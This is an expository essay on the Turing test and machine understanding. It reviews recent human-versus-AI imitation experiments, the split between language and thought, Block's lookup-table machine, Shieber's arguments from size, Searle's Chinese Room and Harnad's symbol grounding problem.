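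In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026, Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks. Three were mainly about language: writing captions for pictures, word association (giving the first word that comes to mind after a cue word), and holding a conversation. The other three were about vision: naming the main colour in a picture, listing three things in it, and moving the eyes over it. The researchers then showed the answers to 1,916 other people and asked whether each came from a human or a machine. In most of these tests, the judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and could not ask questions.

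They also trained simple computer programs, called classifiers, to make the same judgement, using numerical summaries of answers labelled as human or machine. The study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, gives the following results. Guessing would produce 50 per cent in the middle columns.

| Task | Human answers that people recognised as human | Machine answers that people recognised as machine | How the trained classifier compared |
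|---|---|---|---|
| Picture captions | 67% | 46% | Better (72% and 83%) |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | Much better |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | Similar on human sentences, better on machine ones (65% and 67%) |
| Main colour | 55% | 61% | Worse |
| Objects in a picture | 53% | 63% | Better (90% and 72%) |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | Better (79% and 80%) |

Word association was the task on which people did worst overall. The best imitator was a version of GPT-3, a 2020 model. Judges took its associations for human 59 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for real human associations. So a system that had only processed text could produce associations that people judged to be human about as often as real ones. French had thought this impossible without a human life.

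But French's interrogator comes with data from many people and looks for small departures from the human pattern, so the trained classifier is a better stand-in than an unaided judge looking at a single word. The classifier did find a difference, and it still beat human judges when the answers came from a system that was not in its training data. Something in the machines' associations therefore distinguished them from people. This may or may not have been the lack of a human life, since a classifier will use any regularity that separates the two sets, including quirks of how a particular program picks its words. The experiment also did not include rating questions such as the one about dry leaves. French was right that a well-equipped examiner can use associations to identify a machine, at least for the systems in this study, but he was wrong about how much of human experience a machine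 could pick up from text.

Skill at detecting machines also has little to do with general ability. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports an experiment in which seven chatbots acted as judges and identified only three AI participants in 98 tests. The classifiers that did so well in the study by Zhang and colleagues could do nothing except detect machines. They also picked up different signs than people did. Blenderbot, an early chatbot, was the hardest system for people to detect in conversation and the easiest for the classifier.

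### Why fluent speech misleads

Language and thought are separate abilities, but people have good reason to take fluent conversation as a sign of thought, because in their experience the two nearly always go together. Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues set out the evidence that they are separate in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2024). A network of areas, mostly in the left half of the brain, becomes active when a person reads, listens or speaks. It responds very little when the same person does arithmetic or solves a logic puzzle, for which the brain uses other areas. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all ability to produce or understand language after a stroke, can still do sums, play chess and work out what another person is thinking.

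Mahowald and his colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to get things done in the world. Functional competence draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, and a grasp of the situation and of other people. They argued that language models had largely mastered formal competence but were much less reliable at functional competence. Judges who miss the distinction infer good thought from good language, which the paper describes as a mistake. They can also make the opposite mistake and decide that a system knows nothing about language because it reasons badly.

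A person with global aphasia would fail the Turing test despite thinking perfectly well, so the evidence from the brain counts against using the test as a requirement for intelligence. That evidence bears less directly on what a pass means. It shows that fluency and reasoning can be separate abilities, so an interrogator who sees only fluency learns little about reasoning. It can't show that they are separate in a particular model, because a network trained on text need not divide the work as the human brain does, and engineers now train models specifically to reason. Testing how well a model reasons requires giving it problems to reason about, which the interrogators in San Diego did in about one game in eight.

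### Humanlikeness or intelligence?

In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the Turing test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness", because everyone already knows that AI can answer many questions faster and more accurately than people. In 1950, a machine would most obviously have been given away by its lack of intelligence. Once machines can do arithmetic and solve chess problems, the result depends on other differences between them and people.

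The win rates strongly support him. GPT-4.5 was the same network with and without its persona, so whatever intelligence it had was the same, yet the persona doubled its win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. Without the persona, it did not do significantly better than ELIZA, which cannot follow a conversation. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, too, success at imitation had little to do with success by ordinary measures. One captioning system scored higher than another on those measures but was easier to recognise as a machine.

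On this reading, GPT-4.5 could beat real people because it came closer to what interrogators expect a human to be like, not because it was more human. Jones and Bergen add that the human witnesses had no persona to follow, and might have done as well as the model if told to act like an introverted 19-year-old. The result also depends on what people expect of machines, which will change. Hayes and Ford made the same point in 1995 about programs like ELIZA.

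The test arguably still measures something about intelligence. Jones and Bergen argue that a machine cannot win through superficial tricks, since it has to seem more human than a real person who is answering the same interrogator. That is too strong, because style may well decide a game between two witnesses who both give sensible answers. But a witness has to give sensible answers before style can matter. ELIZA could not have responded to what the interrogator meant, whatever persona it was given, and its win rate on Prolific fell from 27 per cent in the short games to 17 per cent in the long ones. The models that passed could answer whatever came up for a quarter of an hour, which no program could do before language models. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that the test, at least as first conceived, has now been passed, and treats the result as one piece of evidence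 among many about the intelligence of chatbots. Some philosophers include it in a larger case for general intelligence.

Passing the Turing test is decent evidence that a machine can follow and sustain an ordinary conversation in character. This takes some understanding of what people say, in the everyday sense that the replies depend on it. The score is a poor guide to anything beyond that, because once two systems can both hold a conversation, the better imitator is not necessarily more intelligent.

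Many people would not say a machine had passed until it had faced expert judges in longer sessions. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass by 2029, and their rules give each of three judges two hours with each hidden player. There is some evidence that longer conversations help interrogators. LLaMa won 65 per cent of its five-minute games and 56 per cent of its fifteen-minute games, with the same persona and Prolific interrogators in both, though the difference could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also ran live three-party conversations. Interrogators identified GPT-3.5-Turbo every time, partly because it sometimes announced that it was an AI and could not answer. They made mistakes against a LLaMA model with its safeguards switched off, but fewer as the conversations grew longer.

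The evidence on expertise is mixed. Jones and Bergen found no link between how much interrogators said they knew about language models and how often they were right. Zhang and colleagues recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other people at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. Practice with feedback made no significant difference in their experiments. Critics ask for interrogators with real expertise, hours of questioning and a reason to try hard, and none of these people had all three.

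If such a panel did expose every current model, what the result showed would depend on how the experts did it. They could identify a machine by typing nonsense, trying jailbreaks or noticing that a witness knew too much, without learning whether it understood them. Making the contest harder in this way makes it a better test of imitation, but it would become a better test of understanding only if the experts questioned the witnesses as Turing's examiner questioned the author of the sonnet, and reported both whether they thought each witness was human and whether its answers stood up to questioning.

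## Could a machine give intelligent answers just by looking them up?

People saw through ELIZA and the Loebner programs once they asked the right questions, so a defender of the Turing test could blame weak interrogators for those programs' successes. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that no interrogator could expose within the time allowed, and argued that it would still have no intelligence. The machine stores a suitable reply to everything anyone could type and looks up the one it needs. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had mentioned such a machine in 1956, as Shieber (2006) notes in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, but Block worked out the details and used the machine to argue against every purely behavioural definition of intelligence.

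### A capacity, not a successful test

Block wanted to refute the best behavioural definition of intelligence available, so he began by improving it. He used "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

The crudest definition is that a thing is intelligent if it passes the Turing test. This makes intelligence depend on the judges, who may fall for a program like ELIZA or reject an intelligent machine because its style reveals that it is a machine. To avoid relying on judges, Block supposed that someone could specify in purely behavioural terms what makes a series of replies "sensible". He doubted that anyone could, but granted the point to his opponents for the sake of argument.

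One good conversation is not enough to count a machine as intelligent, because it could be a fluke. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives the example of a machine that types at random and, by an astronomically unlikely accident, produces plausible answers. So the definition has to cover how the machine would have replied to remarks nobody made. But requiring a reliable tendency to reply sensibly would exclude an intelligent being that was paralysed or had decided to act stupid. Such a being still has the capacity to reply sensibly, and would use it if its body or aims were different. Block's final version therefore identifies intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, with the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

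Block's lookup machine is an attempt to describe something that could fake intelligence perfectly without having any. Philosophers had rejected behavioural definitions of pain because a person could feel pain without showing it, or fake it perfectly without feeling any. Behavioural definitions of intelligence had looked less vulnerable, because it seemed that anyone who could fake intelligence perfectly would need intelligence to do it.

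### How the machine works

Only a finite number of typed conversations could fit into an hour-long test, because people can type only so fast and a keyboard has only so many keys. Block imagined a large team of programmers listing them all and keeping those in which the second party's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might ask what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

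When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

A more compact version arranges the conversations as a tree. Each possible opening remark has one reply under it, followed by every possible response to that reply, and each of those responses has one further reply. Block gives examples in a later chapter, *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, where the aunt is named Bubbles. If the judge types "Explain general relativity", she might tell him to ask her nephew, who is the professor. The programmers also have to prepare for nonsense, because the judge can type anything. If he types a row of alternating x's and y's, she might say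 that her nephew had warned her about weird messages.

This machine has the capacity that the definition requires, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Somebody on the team had already thought of every clever remark it makes, as a reply to that exact conversation. If Block is right, two systems could behave the same way in every actual and possible situation, but only one of them be intelligent, because they produce their replies differently. Block calls this view psychologism.

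Psychologism does not require other minds to work like ours. Block imagines meeting Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, and then discovering that their thinking works on quite different principles. He says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they were not intelligent. He claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, merely retrieving stored answers, doesn't count as intelligent. He admits that he can't say much about the richer processing that intelligence needs, but his argument doesn't require him to. We could likewise reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive, even if we had no better one.

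Block argues that our ordinary idea of intelligence already takes account of how someone achieves a performance, so he has not simply given the word "intelligent" a new meaning. His example is a man who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. The man copies each grandmaster's moves on the other board, so the two are really playing each other. Once we know this, we stop admiring his chess.

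### The size of the table

A conversation of 500 words fills about a page. If each word comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible sequences (a 1 followed by 2,000 zeros). Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so even if every atom could store a whole conversation, the table would need the atoms of 10⁴²⁰ universes.

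The tree needs only one reply to each remark, so the number of branches depends only on the interrogator's words. If the interrogator types half of the 500 words, the tree still has 10²⁵⁰ branches. Even this figure is too low, because an interrogator who may type nonsense is not limited to ten sensible continuations for each word.

Block made a similar estimate for an hour of conversation and got 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, limited the interrogator to 85 words a turn, nearly all from a list of the 10,000 most common, and calculated about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks for a single turn. Over fifty exchanges, the machine would need replies at more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ points. The estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what people may type, but the table would be far too big to exist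 under any of them.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block replies that a definition has to hold in every conceivable case, including those the laws of physics rule out. If being intelligent simply meant being able to respond sensibly, an unintelligent machine that could respond sensibly would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. We can describe such a machine without contradicting ourselves, so the definition is wrong.

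In 1981 Block also suggested that the machine might be physically possible after all. If matter were infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, tapes of any length could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that physics limits how much information a region of space can hold, however finely its matter divides. In the later chapter, Block calls the machine logically possible but not physically possible.

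His reply works against a definition, but not against Copeland's more modest claim. That claim was only about the actual world, where a machine that can't exist can't pass the test.

### Shieber's argument from size

Shieber refereed the first Loebner contest and thought it rewarded tricks, but he defends an unrestricted Turing test against Block. He grants that the lookup machine is conceivable and that passing the test therefore cannot prove intelligence with logical certainty, but he asks how close to proof it can come.

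Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, a questioner who has no direct way to check a claim asks unpredictable questions that nobody could keep answering correctly unless the claim were true. A single right answer may be luck, but the chance of getting every answer right by luck soon becomes negligible as the questions continue. He compares this to throwing darts at random at a board that is partly red. After enough throws, the share of darts that land on red is a good guide to how much of the board is red, including the parts that no dart has hit.

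Suppose we say a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible series of remarks. We test a machine on series chosen at random, and it replies sensibly to three-quarters of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do this well is at most about 1 in 500 with 100 trials, and about 1 in 10²⁷ with 1,000.

This matters because a machine needs very little storage to hold good replies for the conversations that actually take place, but a vast amount to hold them for even half of those that could have taken place. A good score on a random sample is also evidence about the possible conversations outside the sample, so a machine that achieves it by lookup must contain a large part of the full table.

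Shieber then calculates how long a conversation the largest possible table could cover. He assumes, very generously, that the universe could hold one bit of information in every region of the smallest size that is meaningful in physics, and rounds the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. The table doubles in size with each bit in the interrogator's remarks, so it would reach 10²⁰⁰ bits after about 670 doublings. English carries only about one bit per character, since much of it is predictable, so the table could cover about 670 characters, or 135 words. People speak that many words in less than a minute. If Shieber's figure for the universe were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would still be only about 800 words.

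In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a machine could keep up a conversation using stored replies, given the time a signal needs to cross the store. A larger store holds more replies, but the machine can't fetch the distant ones in time. Even an ideal machine would last at most about 27 seconds against someone speaking 200 words a minute. A machine with a ball of storage two miles across, at a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

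Typing is slower than speaking, so the number of words is a better guide to the table's size than the number of seconds. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a typical interrogator asked each witness roughly four questions. If the questions averaged ten words, a table covering every set of four would need around 10⁶⁰ entries, which is far more than any computer could store, though fewer than the number of atoms in the universe.

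The argument is weakest in assuming that the questions are a random sample of everything anyone could ask, because real interrogators are much more predictable. Those in San Diego mostly made small talk, and a machine could do well for a while with prepared answers to the usual questions. Shieber himself warns of the "cooked demo", in which someone keeps to subjects the program handles well and onlookers can't tell. Block suggested that a fairly small set of stored conversations, combined with ELIZA's tricks, might do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble during long tests.

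McDermott finds this quite implausible. He suspects that people who have seen a trivial chatbot last a few minutes vaguely imagine that a program ten times longer would last ten times as long. When he wrote, no such program had come close to passing a serious test. The chatbots in the Loebner contests and Eugene Goostman support his view, since their tricks worked only in short or restricted conversations. Shieber's argument is therefore strong when interrogators ask unusual questions and follow up the answers, but weak when they ask common questions.

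Shieber also gives a six-line program that could pass two Turing tests at once by relaying each judge's messages to the other. The program has no intelligence, but it needs almost no storage, so the size argument doesn't rule it out. Test organisers can exclude such programs by making sure that the machine has no outside help.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the lookup machine shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, they can say which of them thought of it. He doesn't think that every program's intelligence belongs to its programmers. If engineers give a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, he argues, the solutions it finds are its own, just as our intelligence is our own even though our parents helped to form it.

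McDermott extends the point by first imagining an actor who answers the interrogator live in the character of Aunt Bertha, which would plainly be cheating. Next, he imagines a huge crowd of actors who each record a reply to one possible remark, and a machine that plays back the reply that fits. The actors then prepare replies for two remarks ahead, then three, until their recordings cover the whole hour. He sees no stage at which the interrogator stops communicating with the actors and starts communicating with a machine. Since a contestant has to pass by its own efforts, he disqualifies any lookup table made this way.

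If that were the full explanation, a pass would at least show that somebody's intelligence was behind the replies. But Block adds in a footnote that his machine would be just as unintelligent if the table had come into existence by a cosmic accident. In his view, the machine is unintelligent because it only matches and retrieves.

McDermott describes another way to make the table, without actors. Suppose that a program could model Aunt Bertha's mind well enough to pass the test, and that we count this program as intelligent. Programmers routinely use software that makes a program run faster without changing what it does, for instance by replacing a loop that repeats an instruction three times with three copies of the instruction. With unlimited space, similar software could go through the model for every possible remark and replace each calculation with its result. Only a gigantic list of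 rules of the form "if the conversation so far is this, type that" would remain, and this list is the lookup table. McDermott finds no step at which the intelligence disappears, and concludes that we can't rule out that the table is intelligent.

This argument is less convincing than it looks. A man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald, so the lack of a decisive step doesn't show that nothing has changed. Also, to replace a calculation with its result, the software first has to carry it out. By the time the table is complete, the model has worked out its side of every possible conversation, and the table is a record of the results. McDermott disqualified the actors' table because it was a recording of their thinking, and it is hard to see why a recording of a program's thinking should be any better.

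The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the machine might have some level of intelligence anyway, because it processes information and produces the right behaviour by doing so. But a jukebox also takes an input, finds the matching record and plays it. Calling the lookup machine intelligent on these grounds would extend the word to things nobody meant it to cover.

### Is something wrong with what the machine says?

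The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence, but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. In his view, Block's example supports a version of behaviourism, and there may be "chaos inside" as far as psychology is concerned.

An observer with enough freedom could detect some of the machine's failings. It has no information about events after the programmers finished their work. In the tree version, it always gives the same replies to the same remarks, so judges who compared notes would become suspicious. When the hour is up, it has no replies left.

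Block had considered two of these. Someone who had spent 25 years on a desert island would know no recent news but could still be intelligent. People have a time limit too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years. One may object that death and tiredness stop people, whereas the machine runs out of replies. Block agrees that people might go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never lost interest. But drawing this contrast means distinguishing a person's ability to think from their memory and motivation, which already involves talking about what goes on inside.

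Block also argues that the same method could control a robot's whole behaviour. If the robot's senses worked like a film camera, delivering pictures made of a limited number of dots, it could receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a lifetime. Programmers could in principle prepare an action for each sequence.

Ben-Yami's view is a good reason to vary a test and extend it, because any particular table has a limit that someone could exceed. But it doesn't justify relying on a test of fixed length, because the programmers can prepare for whatever length the organisers choose, and within that length the machine's replies are sensible by definition.

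### Is a language model a lookup table?

The size argument applies directly to language models because we know roughly how much they can store. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the values that training adjusts. A trillion parameters at 16 bits each make 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, or two trillion bytes. By Shieber's method, a lookup table of that size could cover only about 44 bits of conversation, or about nine words from the interrogator. The other figures below come from the same calculation.

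| Store | Capacity in bits | Interrogator's words before a full table runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a trillion parameters | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 9 |
| Ball two miles across, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 2 × 10²⁸ | 19 |
| Observable universe, by a stricter physical limit | 10¹²⁰ | 80 |
| Observable universe, Shieber's rounded-up figure | 10²⁰⁰ | 135 |

These figures are based on one bit per stored reply, so a real table would run out of space even sooner. LLaMa-3.1-405B did well in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games and later in their fifteen-minute ones, but with fewer than half a trillion parameters, it can't have been looking up whole conversations.

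A language model therefore has to compress, using the same parameters for a great many different conversations. In an example from McDermott, an interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. The full table needs a separate branch for every possible name, and each branch has to repeat everything that could follow. A program that stores the name in one place and retrieves it when needed can use a single branch for all names. The same method lets the program generalise to new cases, such as a name its makers never thought of.

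Generalising in this way isn't enough for understanding, since ELIZA's templates did it too. But ELIZA could not stay sensible through long and unpredictable conversations. To do that, a small system has to capture much more of what those conversations have in common.

A language model can also have memorised a great deal. Two trillion bytes would hold the plain text of about three million books, which leaves plenty of room for famous puzzles, stock jokes and examination answers. The same model may recall one answer and work out the next, and the two may look equally good to the person asking. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data, is therefore a serious problem for anyone who tests a model with published questions. But a model that proves a previously unproved theorem can't have found the finished proof in its training data, though it may have found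 many of the ideas there.

People sometimes credit a model's intelligence to whoever wrote the text it learned from. Block's example of the pun helps to show when this is fair. If a model repeats somebody's joke in the setting it was written for, the credit belongs to the joke's writer. But if the model replies sensibly to a conversation that nobody has had before, no writer thought of that reply to that conversation. The writers supplied the material, as teachers and books do for a student, and the model still had to produce a reply that fitted.

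### What intelligence is, and what a pass is evidence for

Block needs only one conceivable case of sensible behaviour without intelligence to support his argument about what intelligence is. His machine is a persuasive case. It still seems only to play back finished work, despite its impossible size and McDermott's way of building it. Intelligence is therefore probably not the same thing as a capacity to give sensible replies, and how a system produces them matters.

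The evidence a pass provides depends on which machines could exist. No machine could hold the full lookup table for even a page of conversation, so the possibility of lookup gives almost no reason to doubt a real machine that has answered unpredictable questions for an hour.

Other unintelligent methods may need less space than a lookup table. Block imagines a computer that predicts your behaviour by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. It could run for years without more storage, and he thought it arguably had no intelligence. He said much the same of a robot that works out your replies from a complete theory of your psychology, though Shieber reports that Block later thought this went too far. Most people agree that the lookup table is unintelligent, but they disagree about machines like these. Anyone who suspects that a language model converses without intelligence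 has to propose a method that would fit inside the model and could handle unanticipated questions. They could then look for that method by asking questions on which it should fail, or by studying the network's computations.

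## Could a machine answer well and understand nothing?

Nobody could build Ned Block's lookup machine, and Block accepted that a machine with richer processing might be intelligent. The American philosopher John Searle (1980), however, argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a computer could give perfect answers in Chinese and understand none of them, whatever program it was running. His argument doesn't depend on the program's size or method, so the calculations that show the lookup machine can't be built don't count against it.

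### The Chinese Room

Searle was responding to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written in the 1970s to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a reader knows that he didn't. Schank's programs could answer such questions because the programmers had supplied a "script" of what normally happens in restaurants. Some researchers held that a program like this literally understands the story, and that it explains how people understand stories. Searle called this view "strong AI". He did not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind.

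To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese, and sits in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese. He follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, identifying each one only by its shape. Unknown to him, the writing consists of a script, a story about a hamburger and some questions, and he is passing out the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any of the story.

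The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the reasoning in roughly this form:

1. If strong AI is true, some program gives an understanding of Chinese to anything that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program and still not understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

In 1984 Searle added a more general argument. He said that a program only manipulates symbols by their shapes (syntax), whereas a mind has thoughts about things (semantics). Manipulating shapes is never enough to produce such thoughts, he argued, so a program is never enough to produce a mind. The philosopher David Chalmers parodied this by arguing that a recipe is only a string of symbols, that symbols can't make anything crumbly, and that following a recipe therefore can't produce a crumbly cake. A running program, unlike a written one, is a physical process, and Searle's general argument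 doesn't explain why that process couldn't produce understanding. He relied on the Chinese room to show that it wouldn't.

Searle wrote that he could have "any formal program you like" and still understand nothing. That would include a language model, since a person could in principle do all its arithmetic with pencil and paper. But he regarded the brain as a machine, and allowed that Martians made of different stuff might also have thoughts. He claimed that anything that understands must share the brain's power to produce understanding, and that running the right program doesn't guarantee this power.

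### Does the whole room understand?

According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. On this view, Searle is doing the work of a computer's processor, which need not understand anything itself. Block was among the first to make this reply. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which Chinese word meant "hamburger". He added that his stomach could also be described as processing information, so anyone who credited the room with understanding might have to credit his stomach too.

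However, memorising the rules need not make Searle and the system the same thing. The philosopher David Cole imagines asking the room, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would come from the program and its data, so they would not be about Searle and might express opinions he rejects. If running the program creates a mind, that mind is not his, and he might know nothing of what it understands. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, finds this "spooky", since people don't normally acquire a second mind by memorising rules.

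But people don't normally do anything like what Searle describes. A language model that uses a trillion parameters for every word does about two trillion multiplications and additions per word. A person doing one a second would need more than 60,000 years to produce a single word. Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker both think the room's slowness misleads us. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, replies that physics explains why the slow waves are invisible, whereas nobody has a reason to expect symbol manipulation to turn into understanding above a certain speed or complexity.

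Searle's answer to the systems reply fails as a proof because a part can lack what the whole has, just as no single neuron understands English. But his critics haven't shown that the system does understand, only that the man's own report is poor evidence of whether it does.

### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics concede that the room understands nothing and propose to add what is missing. In the robot reply, the computer controls a body with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see hamburgers and pick them up. Searle pointed out that this gives up the claim that the program alone is enough for understanding. He also thought that adding a body wouldn't help. If some of the symbols coming into the room came from the camera, and some of the symbols the man sent out moved the robot's arms, he would still be shuffling symbols without knowing that there was a robot.

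The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this shows only that a man with a rulebook is the wrong sort of link between a symbol and the world, and that some other link might be the right one. Fodor could not say what the right link was, which left a research question that Harnad later took up.

The brain-simulator reply supposes that the program copies every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker who is reading the story. If the copy doesn't understand, it is hard to see why the speaker does. In response, Searle imagined following a rulebook to open valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each connection between neurons. Neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese, he said, because the simulation copies the pattern of firing but not the brain's power to cause understanding. Harnad likewise observed that a simulated aeroplane doesn't fly. But a simulated calculator does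 add, and the two sides disagree about whether a simulation of understanding would also be the real thing.

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing your neurons one at a time with chips that did the same thing. If Searle is right, you would keep talking as before but eventually stop meaning anything by it. Unlike the entries in McDermott's lookup table, the chips do the processing themselves, so it is harder to say what is missing. Searle can insist that something is, but he never specified which powers of the brain matter, so nobody can check whether the chips have them.

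### What are we attributing to other people?

The other-minds reply is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson, that we should judge computers by their behaviour because we judge other people that way. Searle replied that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argued that understanding can't just be a program and its output, because the room has both without understanding. This argument assumes that the room doesn't understand, so anyone who accepts the systems reply will reject it.

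The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the objection that if two creatures could behave identically while only one understood, natural selection could not have favoured the one that did. Searle could answer that understanding helps to produce the behaviour in humans, even if a machine can produce it in another way. But he would then need a way to tell whether understanding had helped to produce a given behaviour.

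Searle gave behaviour more weight than his reputation suggests. He agreed that if a robot with a simulated brain behaved just like a person, it would be rational, "indeed irresistible", to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we should change our verdict if we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. James Moor also thought that later discoveries could overturn a pass on the Turing test, but he did not share Searle's view that finding any program would be enough to do so.

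### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad agrees with Searle about programs that only manipulate symbols, but is more definite about what they lack. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks us to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up characters only leads to more characters. Someone who already knew another language might manage it, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, by relying on that language and on their experience of the world. Harnad thinks someone with no first language and only the dictionary could not. A purely symbolic program is in this second position. The grounding problem is how a system's symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them.

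His proposed solution starts with the senses. A creature that sees horses forms internal copies of the shapes they cast on its eyes, which let it tell one horse from another. It also learns which features distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has them. Once it has learned some names this way, it can learn others by description. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is without having seen one. *Symbol grounding and the origin of language* supports this picture with studies of dictionaries, and reports that they contain a core of more concrete words which people learn early, by direct experience, and from which they can learn the rest by definition.

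### Harnad's ladder of tests

If words get their meaning from dealings with things, a text-only test leaves out the source of that meaning. Harnad therefore ranks possible tests by how much of a person the machine has to match.

| Level | What the machine must match |
|---|---|
| t1 | A fragment of human ability, such as playing chess |
| T2 | Everything a person can do in written conversation |
| T3 | T2, and everything a person can do with a body among real objects |
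| T4 | T3, and the internal workings of a human brain and body |
| T5 | T4, down to the molecules |

T2 is the Turing test, except that Harnad requires the machine to keep passing for a lifetime, as a pen-pal would, rather than for one evening. Each higher level of test can be passed in fewer ways. For example, there are far more ways to build a chess player than to build something that can do everything a person can. This is the ordinary scientific problem of underdetermination, in which the same observations fit more than one explanation.

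Harnad rejects T2 because of the Chinese Room. He says the argument works only because a program is the same whatever runs it, so Searle can take the computer's place and report that he understands nothing. Searle can't do this with a robot. To take the place of everything in a machine that sees, he would have to turn light into signals himself. If he used his own eyes, he would be seeing. If he left it to the camera, he would be only part of the system, and his ignorance would show nothing about the rest.

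That last step is the systems reply, which Harnad dismisses when there is no camera, because Searle can absorb a rulebook but not a camera. A defender of T2 could answer that a particular computer running the program might understand even though a man running it doesn't. Harnad notes that accepting this answer means giving up the idea that only the program matters. But Searle's argument would then fail against the machine even if it had no body.

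Harnad stops at T3 because T4 requires too much. Some details of the brain must matter to having a mind and others must not, but we can't know which, and we don't scan one another's brains before assuming that other people have minds. Harnad imagines learning that nine friends of forty years are man-made. Three have different internal workings from ours, three work like us but are made of synthetic materials, and three match us down to the last molecule. He thinks none of them should lose their civil rights. Most readers will probably agree, but partly because being wrong would be terrible, which is more a reason for caution than evidence that all nine have minds. Harnad himself says that passing T3 would not prove that a machine has a mind.

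Harnad suspected that only a machine that could pass T3, which tests robotic as well as verbal abilities, could pass T2, the text-only test. In 1991 he found it hard to imagine a machine chatting coherently about objects "till doomsday" from hearsay alone. Language models have not been tested over a lifetime of correspondence, but they have gone much further on hearsay than his view suggested they would. *Language writ large*, his later dialogue with ChatGPT, maintains that such models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that some of their apparent depth comes from constraints present in human language at a very large scale.

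### The octopus and what text contains

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller restated the grounding problem for language models. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, retell their story of an octopus that eavesdrops on two people on land. The octopus learns to use their words correctly but has never seen anything they talk about. If it has to pick out a coconut, knowing which words go with "coconut" will not help. Bender and Koller concluded that a model trained only on text can't learn meanings, however well it predicts what comes next.

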